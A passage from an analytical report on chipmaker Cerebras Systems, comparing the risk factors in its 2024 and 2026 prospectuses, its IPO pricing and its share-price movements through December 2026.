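The exact profit depends on the number of shares, but the result is positive for any count below about 285 million. Cerebras was still not making money from its customers, since it had an operating loss of about $33 million, or 14% of core revenue, even with the same two costs added back. That loss was smaller than the 23% to 25% the company had forecast.

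The core profit came from the $73 million of interest and other items, a plausible return on the $8.6 billion of cash and investments that Cerebras held at the end of June. Most of that came from the IPO, and the interest will shrink as the company spends the money on machines and data centres.

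## Which risks changed between the 2024 and 2026 filings

The "risk factors" section of a US prospectus describes what could harm the company's business or share price. Cerebras's ran to 46 pages in September 2024 and 57 in May 2026. In 2024, the company's biggest concern was G42, both as a customer and as a future shareholder. By 2026, it had removed the risk about selling shares to G42 and added the risk of failing to meet its commitments to OpenAI.

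The order of the warnings changed too. In 2024, Cerebras put export controls fifth, straight after its reliance on G42, and its cloud business 17th. In 2026, it put the cloud business and its data centres fifth to eighth. Companies tend to put the risks they take most seriously near the front, though the order is not a strict ranking.

| Risk | September 2024 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
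| G42's share purchase | 22.9 million shares, waiting for CFIUS | Agreement lapsed in 2025 | Gone |
| Reliance on G42 | 87% of revenue | 24% of revenue | Smaller |
| Reliance on a few customers | Mainly G42 | OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS | Same risk, more names |
| Export controls | Licence needed for the Emirates | New laws affecting the Emirates could cut demand | Still there |
| One maker of wafers | No long-term commitment from TSMC | No long-term commitment from TSMC | Same terms, more at stake |
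| Nvidia's dominance | "A dominant incumbent" | "A dominant incumbent" | Same |
| Accounting controls | Two material weaknesses | First annual management report due in early 2028 | No annual report yet |
| Accumulated losses | $728.2 million | $905.3 million | Larger |
| OpenAI's right to terminate | – | Late delivery could cost the contract and make the loan due | New |
| Exclusivity | – | No sales of certain products to some of OpenAI's rivals | New |
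| AWS agreement | – | Binding term sheet, final contract still open | New, settled in June |
| Data centres | A brief mention of leases | Long leases, delays and disputes | Much larger |
| Voting power | No shares with extra votes | Some shares with 20 votes each | New |

### Export licences for the Emirates

Under the US export rule of October 2023, Cerebras needs a licence to ship its machines to the Emirates, but not to install them for G42 in the United States. The one licence for the Emirates that Cerebras described in 2024 allowed it to ship the CS-2 to G42. That licence had little commercial value by then, because Cerebras had already stopped selling the CS-2. Shipping a CS-3 to MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi would almost certainly have needed a separate licence, because the CS-3 is more powerful and the university is a different customer.

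Cerebras also warned that the Commerce Department might act too slowly on a licence, grant it only for a limited time, or attach conditions that the customer would not accept. The rules could prevent Cerebras from servicing machines it had already delivered. Customers facing delays might turn to chip suppliers in China, Europe or Israel.

US policy then changed direction in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world and capped the computing power that countries such as the Emirates could import. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The older licence requirement for the Emirates remained. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

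These decisions made approval for the Emirates more likely, but it still depended on the US administration in office. In less than a year, the US government had planned a cap, abandoned it and approved a large sale. Cerebras earns most of its revenue from two customers in Abu Dhabi, so it remains exposed to further changes in policy.

In 2024, Cerebras warned of changes in the law affecting G42 or "the regions in which it operates". Its 2026 warning was more specific, naming OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and the United Arab Emirates. G42 and MBZUAI still provided 74% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, though their share was shrinking as OpenAI bought more.

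The move to renting out computing reduces the need for licences, because the machines can stay in countries where Cerebras does not need one. Its new sites in Canada, France, Finland and Norway are outside the groups of countries that the 2023 rule covers. But governments can also regulate remote use. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those that train large AI models. Cerebras warned that such a rule could raise its costs and limit which customers it can serve.

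### One manufacturer and no reserved capacity

Cerebras designs its processors but owns no chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures for some of Cerebras's competitors, makes every wafer. In both filings, Cerebras said it had no formal long-term commitment from TSMC, which could cut deliveries at short notice or raise its prices.

Cerebras buys almost all its components and manufacturing through purchase orders, which oblige the supplier to deliver only a stated quantity at a stated price. Under a reserved-capacity agreement, the supplier commits part of its future production, usually in return for a prepayment or a promise to buy. Purchase orders cost Cerebras less if demand falls short, because it has not committed to buying years of wafers it cannot use. In a shortage, however, suppliers serve larger customers with long-term agreements first.

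Cerebras's practice of not securing wafers far ahead was a bigger risk in 2026 than in 2024. Most of its customers in 2024 bought machines one order at a time, so its sales weren't fixed far ahead either. By 2026, it had promised OpenAI 750 megawatts of computing capacity by set dates without securing the wafers needed to deliver it.

In CS-4 racks, that is about 17,500 wafers, or nearly 500 a month for three years. Cerebras would need more to cover spoiled wafers, spare machines and other customers. It also has to order early, because wafers take a long time to make and the number of usable ones varies. Ordering too few delays deliveries, and ordering too many may leave it with stock that has little resale value.

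Replacing TSMC would be slow because Cerebras and TSMC jointly developed the steps for making a wafer-sized processor, and another manufacturer would have to develop its own. Moving to another TSMC factory might also be slow, since Cerebras designs most of its products for one process, "typically at one particular fabrication facility". An earthquake or a conflict over Taiwan could therefore stop production.

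Cerebras warned in both filings that a disaster may excuse a supplier from delivering to Cerebras without excusing Cerebras from delivering to its customers. In 2024, it also said that a supplier's late shipments at the end of 2023 had delayed a customer's order, although Cerebras still met its contract. In 2026, it wrote more bluntly that some suppliers "have failed to deliver".

An ordinary shortage may be less likely than these warnings suggest, because Cerebras does not depend on the parts of the supply chain that were scarcest in 2026. But that could change in later years, and TSMC has not promised otherwise.

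### Weaknesses in the accounting controls

A company's internal controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts, such as having a second person check a calculation. A **material weakness** is a fault in those procedures serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that a significant error will reach the published accounts, whether or not one has.

Cerebras admitted two such weaknesses for 2022 and 2023. It had too few people with the expertise to review its accounts on time and apply the accounting rules correctly, particularly for revenue, inventory and shares. It also had poor controls over its computer systems, including "ineffective segregation of duties". Segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive task between people so that, for example, whoever adds a new supplier cannot also approve payments to it.

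The first weakness concerned some of the most difficult parts of the later accounts, such as the promise of shares to G42, the customers' warrants and the staff share awards. Cerebras's individual sales are also large, so recording one in the wrong quarter could noticeably change its reported growth.

By September 2024, Cerebras had hired more accounting staff and begun to introduce new controls, but it did not claim that the problems were solved. It considers a weakness repaired only when the new controls have worked for long enough and management has tested them.

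A newly listed company does not have to include management's assessment of its internal controls until its second annual report. For Cerebras, that is the report on 2027, due in early 2028. An outside auditor's opinion on the controls will come later still if the company remains an emerging growth company.

Cerebras will probably lose its emerging growth company status at the end of 2027. A company loses the status if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, and Cerebras plans to more than triple its revenue that year, from just under $1 billion in 2026. Management's report and the auditor's opinion on internal controls would then be due at the same time.

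The audited accounts in the prospectus offer a different kind of assurance, because auditors check whether the published figures are fairly stated and may correct an error that the company's staff missed. Cerebras changed its auditor before the 2026 offering, but the change alone is not evidence of a problem.

### Shares with 20 votes

Cerebras introduced its high-vote shares between the two offerings. In its first draft of June 2024, it planned to sell "common stock". By September, it had Class A shares for the public and non-voting Class N shares for G42. The founders and early investors would have had the same votes per share as the public.

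In 2026, Cerebras turned the existing ordinary and preferred shares into a new Class B and sold new Class A shares to the public:

| Class | Votes per share | Main holders at the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Buyers in the IPO |
| B | 20 | Founders, early investors and staff |
| N | 0 | G42, with more reserved for OpenAI and Amazon |

The three classes have the same rights in every other respect. Class B held about 99.2% of the votes after the offering. That implies roughly 186 million Class B shares with 3.7 billion votes, compared with 30 million votes for the shares sold to the public. IPO buyers therefore paid $5.55 billion for about 14% of the shares and 0.8% of the votes.

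The 99.2% figure slightly overstates Class B's share of the votes because it leaves out a conversion due when the offering closed. About 10.8 million Class B shares held by current and former staff and other service providers were to become Class A, which lowers Class B's share of the votes to 98.8% on the same estimate. The conversion also concentrates control among the founders and early investors who kept their Class B shares, since the converted shares lose their extra votes.

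Later sales will weaken this control only slowly. A Class B holder can convert each share into one Class A share at any time. If holders converted half of the 186 million, Class B would still have about 94% of the votes. Class B keeps a majority of the votes as long as it makes up more than about 4.8% of the voting shares.

Public investors in Cerebras cannot outvote the Class B holders on the election of directors or on major decisions such as mergers. Under the 2024 plan, Cerebras would also have limited their influence, by electing directors for staggered three-year terms and letting only the chief executive or a majority of the board call a special meeting. But outside investors could still have gained control then by buying enough shares.

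Supporters of such structures argue that they let a company pursue long projects without pressure from short-term investors. This argument partly fits Cerebras, which spent years on a processor that few people wanted at first. The extra votes also limit the power of its customers. If OpenAI earned its whole warrant and converted the shares to Class A, it would have less than 1% of the votes, compared with about 13% if every share had one vote.

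More than one person holds Class B shares, and these holders lose as much per share as the public if the price falls. But they can disagree with the public about when to sell the company, how much to pay its executives or how many new shares to issue. New shareholders cannot remove the people who make these decisions and have to rely on their judgement.

### What Cerebras removed and what it took on

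Cerebras removed one serious risk, the unfinished share sale to G42. It had agreed that, if the government blocked the purchase, it would try to negotiate "a suitable economic solution" that reflected what G42 would have gained from the shares. The companies had not discussed what form this would take. Cerebras put its liability to G42 at $363.3 million at the end of 2024, which gives an idea of the amount that could have been at issue. The end of the agreement spared IPO investors a share of that cost.

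Cerebras still relied on a dominant customer. In 2024, it warned that G42 might need less computing or buy it from a competitor, and in 2026 it gave almost the same warning about OpenAI, G42 and MBZUAI. OpenAI's loan also poses a larger version of a risk Cerebras already faced in 2024, that a customer could reclaim its money. Some customers had paid in advance for machines, and Cerebras had to keep that money for their orders and might have to refund the unspent part on demand.

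The main danger with G42 was a political decision in Washington or Abu Dhabi, which Cerebras could do little about. Much now depends on whether Cerebras delivers to OpenAI on time. This gives management more control, but it also makes the other risks more dangerous. If a late building or a missing shipment of wafers delayed a tranche of capacity, OpenAI might be able to terminate the contract, and that could make the loan due.

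Cerebras lists these risks under separate headings, as companies usually do, so readers have to work out how one could cause another. Risk factors also rarely include probabilities. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. The eleven additional pages of warnings therefore don't prove that Cerebras had become riskier.

Investors can't tell from a risk factor how much damage an event will do. The warning about G42 came true in 2025, when G42 halved its purchases. Yet Cerebras's revenue grew by 76% that year, because MBZUAI bought far more.

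The most useful risk disclosures are often those that describe what has already happened. In May 2026, Cerebras disclosed that it had been in disputes with data centre providers and had given customers credits or refunds for poor service. It wrote that late data centres and similar failures "have and may again" cost it money in damages or penalties. Six months later, Morgan Stanley's analysts reported that Cerebras's cloud capacity for large customers was behind the contractual schedule.

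## How the shares were priced and how they have traded

On 4 May 2026, Cerebras and its banks set a first price range with a midpoint of $120 a share. On 13 May they priced the shares at $185, 54% above that midpoint. On the first day of trading, some investors paid more than $380. By 4 December the shares had fallen to $105.36, 43% below the offering price.

### From $120 to $185

During a road show, the banks ask each fund how many shares it wants and what it will pay. One fund may order 200,000 shares at any price, and another may order 500,000 but only at $140 a share or less. The banks enter the orders in a list called the book, which shows them how many shares they could sell at each price.

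The orders overstate real demand because funds ask for more shares than they want in a popular offering, expecting to receive only part of their request. Early interest of more than $10 billion was nearly three times the $3.5 billion that Cerebras would have raised at the top of its first price range, but some of that excess probably came from this over-ordering.

On 11 May, Cerebras raised the price range to $150–$160 a share and added 2 million shares to the offering. Raising the range helps the banks find out how much investors will pay, because funds with a limit below the new range have to raise it or drop out, and the banks can see how many stay. Enough orders evidently remained, since the final price was $185, which was $25 above the top of the range.

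Banks rarely charge the highest price at which they could sell every share. They want some funds to get fewer shares than they ordered, so that those funds buy more once trading starts. A low price also rewards funds for revealing what they would pay. For this reason, shares priced above the company's first range often rise sharply on the first day.

The table gives two valuations of Cerebras at each step. The first counts only the shares that would exist after the offering, about 220 million. The second also counts staff options and awards and the customers' warrants, for a total of about 297 million shares. That total is implied by the $35.7 billion valuation in Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026).

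| Date in May | Price per share | Shares offered | Money raised | Value, existing shares | Value with options and warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | $120 (middle of range) | 28 million | $3.36 billion | $26 billion | $36 billion |
| 11 May | $155 (middle of range) | 30 million | $4.65 billion | $34 billion | $46 billion |
| 13 May | $185 (final) | 30 million | $5.55 billion | $41 billion | $55 billion |

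The extra $65 a share on 30 million shares brought in $1.95 billion. In March, Bloomberg had expected the whole offering to raise about that much.

The higher valuation counts about 80 million more shares than the lower one. OpenAI's and Amazon's warrants account for 36 million of these, and most of the others probably belong to staff. The higher valuation is the better guide to what buyers were paying for, since OpenAI and the staff will get most of their shares for almost nothing. But OpenAI earns most of its shares only by buying computing, so the higher valuation also depends on OpenAI making those purchases.

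### The extra 4.5 million shares

The $5.55 billion leaves out the banks' option to buy 4.5 million more shares. They used all of it, which brought the total to $6.38 billion, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Shares Fall Back After Whirlwind IPO Debut*.

Banks use such an option to steady the price. They usually start by selling investors extra shares they don't yet own. If the price then falls below the offer price, the banks buy those shares on the market, which supports the price. If it rises, buying on the market would lose them money, so they buy new shares from the company instead. With Cerebras trading far above $185, buying from the company was much cheaper.

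The banks kept $4.3475 of each $185 share, or 2.35%, according to Cerebras's final prospectus. Their fees on 34.5 million shares came to $150 million, leaving the company $6.23 billion. That is $813 million more than the $5.42 billion on the prospectus cover, because the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Those extra shares reduced existing shareholders' stake by about another 2% of the company.

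### The first day

The shares opened at $350 on 14 May, 89% above the offer price. They rose to about $385 before the exchange temporarily halted trading. They closed at $311, 68% above the offer price, according to the Miami Herald's *Cerebras stock faces 10% drop reality check after massive IPO debut*. Anyone who bought at the opening and held until the close lost 11%. The next day the shares fell another 10%, to $279.72.

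Particle.news calculated that at these prices the company was worth 130 to 134 times its revenue of the past year. That counts only existing shares. With options and warrants included, the closing price of $311 valued Cerebras at about $93 billion, or more than 180 times its 2025 revenue.

Cerebras had reserved 1.5 million shares at the offer price for long-serving employees and for people its management picked, who could include business partners, friends and family. If they bought all of these shares, their combined paper profit was $189 million by the close.

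### Did Cerebras sell too cheaply?

Selling the 30 million shares at the first day's closing price would have raised another $3.8 billion. Including the banks' extra shares, the difference is $4.3 billion, more than eight times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

On one reading, the existing shareholders lost this money to the funds that received shares in the offering. At $311, Cerebras could have raised the same $6.38 billion by selling 20.5 million shares instead of 34.5 million, and its existing owners would have kept another 6% of the company. The banks had mixed incentives. Their fee rises with the offering price, but an extra $10 per share would have earned them only about $8 million more, and the funds that profit from a low offering price are also their regular customers.

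The other reading is that many of the funds that had ordered shares in the offering would have refused to buy if Cerebras had tried to sell all 34.5 million at $311. The closing price came from the much smaller number of shares that traded that day, while the lock-up kept most of the company's shares off the market. When so few shares are available, a few eager buyers can push up the price.

The later prices support the second reading. The shares closed at $201 on 5 June, according to Webull, before Cerebras had published any results as a listed company and before its directors, officers and outside investors could sell. At that price, the offering would have raised about $550 million more than it did, which is an eighth of the first-day figure.

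By 4 December, however, the 34.5 million shares were worth $2.7 billion less than investors had paid for them. By selling in May, Cerebras got a much higher price than it could have six months later. This does not prove that $185 was too high at the time, because much happened afterwards that neither the banks nor the buyers could have foreseen.

### The price from May to December

The figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

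| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with $185 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, opening | $350 | +89% |
| 14 May | $311 | +68% |
| 15 May | $279.72 | +51% |
| 5 June | $201 | +9% |
| 12 August, before the results | about $261 | +41% |
| 9 October | $164.17 | −11% |
| 6 November | about $90 | −51% |
| 11 November | about $102 | −45% |
| 13 November | $108.72 | −41% |
| Around 20 to 24 November | about $80 | −57% |
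| 30 November | $99.56 | −46% |
| 1 December | about $117 | −37% |
| 4 December | $105.36 | −43% |

The shares probably first fell below the offer price before October, but the date is uncertain. Weiss Ratings' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Down 4.8%* reports that they fell to about $175 on a Tuesday, and gives their lowest price until then as $160.81. They first fell below $160.81 on Monday 12 October, so the Tuesday was 6 October at the latest.

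### The results in June and August

Cerebras published its first results as a listed company on 23 June, after the market closed. Sales beat analysts' forecasts, but the loss was $0.22 a share instead of the expected $0.16. The next morning the shares were down 16.2%, according to Motley Fool's *Why Cerebras Systems Stock Crashed Today* (2026).

Cerebras's forecast of lower profit margins probably hurt its share price more than its loss did. *Cerebras Stock's Volatility Comes as AI Stock Momentum Is Slowing* reports that the shares fell nearly 12% and links the fall to the company's warning that gross margin would drop to between 38% and 41% in 2026, from 47% in the first quarter.

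Shares in AI chipmakers had also plunged around the world on the day of the results, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026), so investors were already nervous. The sector stayed weak into July. Early that month, the main index of US chip shares lost 12% in two days while the Dow Jones index of large companies reached a record, because investors were moving money from chips into software, according to Constantin's *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (2026). AI chip shares were still sliding on 17 July, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

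Cerebras's shares had recovered to about 41% above their offer price by 12 August, when the company published its second set of results. Rooprai and Cherney (2026) reported in *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors* that the shares rose 11.6% during the day and then dropped 16% in late trading, and they attributed the drop to revenue below analysts' estimates. The shares closed the next day down almost 12%.

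The revenue miss is a doubtful explanation for the 12% fall in the shares. Barchart's *Cerebras Stock Sinks 12% on Q2 Revenue Miss* compares revenue of $180 million with estimates of $194 million. But $194 million was also Cerebras's own forecast for core revenue, which adds back the cost of customers' warrants. Analysts were most likely estimating core revenue too, in which case the actual figure of $209.9 million beat their estimates by 8%.

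The fall almost exactly cancelled the previous day's rise, so some traders had probably bought shares shortly before the results in the hope of a bigger surprise. Others may have reacted to the headlines. The shares fell even though OpenAI announced its Ultrafast service on Cerebras machines the same day.

### What drove the fall in October and November

From 9 October to 6 November, the shares fell 45%, from $164.17 to about $90. They had already dropped sharply in late September on the report that OpenAI had chosen Nvidia chips for its newest fast mode.

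Cerebras did not split its shares, a step that can halve the price without costing owners money because each then has twice as many shares. On 1 December, Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) put the company's market value at $24.19 billion, which means about 243 million shares at the previous day's closing price. A two-for-one split would have left well over 400 million. Reuters also compared the price directly with the original $185, which would make no sense after a split. The increase from about 220 million shares in May is small enough to have come from the banks' option, staff awards and customers' warrants.

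The best-documented cause of the fall in Cerebras's shares is a general fall in AI shares. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, lost 5.5% and ended 11.9% below the record it had set in October.

According to the Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), investors feared that higher borrowing costs would slow the building of AI data centres, and some critics thought the shares were in a bubble. Democratic victories in the midterm elections two days earlier had also raised the possibility that governments would force pauses in construction. Voters in both parties were unhappy about how data centres affected their power bills.

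Cerebras had more reason than most chipmakers to worry about a pause. Fewer new data centres would mean fewer orders for any maker of AI chips, but Cerebras also needs data centres for its own cloud, and it was already short of them.

The general sell-off cannot explain the whole fall, because Cerebras was below its offer price by 9 October, in the same month that the Nasdaq set its record. *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Sets New 12-Month Low* (Byerly, 2026) reports that the shares lost about 7% on 12 October and touched roughly $152.

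Ten days later, 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras盘初跌超5%* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the decline since the listing at 40%. It gives no starting price, but the offer price fits best, and a 40% fall from it would put the shares at about $111. If so, most of the fall came before the worst day for the market. Other large technology shares also fell on 22 October, when Meta lost more than 6% and Amazon more than 3%.

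As a rough comparison, Nvidia was 29% below its October peak on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). Cerebras had lost 38% since 9 October, even though its shares were hardly at a peak then. A 29% fall would account for about three quarters of Cerebras's decline. The true figure may be lower, because Nvidia had a problem of its own that week, the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

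Shares that depend on profits many years away tend to fall further when investors become cautious. On the first day of trading in May, buyers valued Cerebras at more than 130 times a year's revenue, so its shares had a long way to fall. This would help explain why Cerebras did worse than Nvidia in October without any bad news, but no source shows how much of the decline it accounts for.

The lock-up that kept insiders from selling their shares ended in stages over the same months, including releases on 14 and 28 October. If it covered all of the roughly 186 million shares held by founders, early investors and staff, each release freed about 17 million on average, half as many as Cerebras had sold in its IPO. The last release, about 9 November, freed around 40 million.

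On 28 October the shares fell as much as 6.7% during trading, according to the Chinese news report *Cerebras跌幅扩大至6.7%* (东方财富网, 2026). A fall of that size was not unusual, although it looks like a response to the release. At the end of November the price was swinging by an average of $11 a day, or 11%, by the measure in EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026). The shares also fell on days with no release, such as 12 and 22 October.

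The shares then rose across the biggest lock-up release, gaining 12.7% from 6 to 11 November while Nvidia lost 6.9%. Investors had known the release dates since May, so they could have sold in advance and bought back once the lock-up was over. The lock-up may therefore have pushed the price down for weeks without causing a visible drop on any one day, which makes its effect almost impossible to separate from the general decline.

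It is also unclear how much the insiders sold, since a release allows them to sell but does not require it. Directors, senior officers and anyone owning more than 10% of a US company's shares must normally report their trades within two business days. Ordinary employees and smaller investment funds do not have to, so a full count of insider sales would also need their private records.

The schedule was costly for staff who wanted to sell at each opportunity. An employee with 1,000 eligible shares could have sold 150 at the closing prices on the first two days for about $44,000. The final 215 would have brought only about $20,000 at the price on 10 November.

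### The second drop, in late November

Cerebras released its third-quarter results on 12 November, after the shares had closed at about $98. Wheatley reported that they rose almost 18% in late trading on strong revenue and the Microsoft deal. By the middle of the next day the gain had shrunk to 8.7%, according to *Cerebras Systems Sees Unusually Large Options Volume (NASDAQ:CBRS)* (Hupp, 2026). InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, dated that weekend, gives a price of $108.72, which would be a rise of 11% on the day.

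Within two weeks the shares had lost all of that gain. *Cerebras stürzt 80 % ab* (2026), a German report from about 24 November, describes a fall of around 80% from the record high of $386.34, which puts the price near $80. Cerebras had just raised its forecasts, so its own results are unlikely to have caused the fall.

AI shares were falling again at the time. On 16 November the Nasdaq lost 2.5%, Nvidia 4.1% and AMD 5.6%, and Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each lost more than 6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). The next day, Nvidia was due to report its first results without Huang.

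Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was also about to list its shares that week in one of the largest IPOs ever. Some funds may have sold other AI shares so they could buy Anthropic's. Such selling is a common worry before a very large offering, but there is no direct evidence that it affected Cerebras.

Well before then, on 14 September, Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it. Cerebras belongs to the first group, and its largest customer, OpenAI, has promised to spend far more than it earns.

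### The jump of 1 December

Cerebras's shares reacted more clearly to its partnership with Nvidia than to any other single piece of news. Right after the announcement, they rose about 26% during the day and closed up 17.29%, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026). The closing gain was well beyond the stock's usual daily swing.

The shares had lost about two thirds of that gain by Friday 4 December, which left them only 6% above their close on 30 November, the day before the announcement. Prior attributes the fall mainly to the report, published on 3 December, that OpenAI's revenue was well short of its target.

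Even after these losses, the shares were expensive compared with those of other chipmakers. Reuters gives the price as a multiple of the profit that analysts expected over the next 12 months:

| Company | Price divided by expected profit |
|---|---|
| Cerebras | 53.5 |
| Intel | 34.1 |
| AMD | 25.2 |
| Nvidia | 9.8 |

At a market value of $24.19 billion, Cerebras's earnings multiple implies an expected profit of about $450 million a year. The company still had an operating loss in the third quarter, even on its core measure, so analysts were counting on very fast growth in 2027.

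The 13 analysts covering the shares rated the stock a "buy" on average, with a median price target of $207, about twice the price at the end of November. Such targets often lag behind a falling price, and several of the banks that sold the IPO publish research on the company, so the gap is weak evidence that the shares were undervalued.
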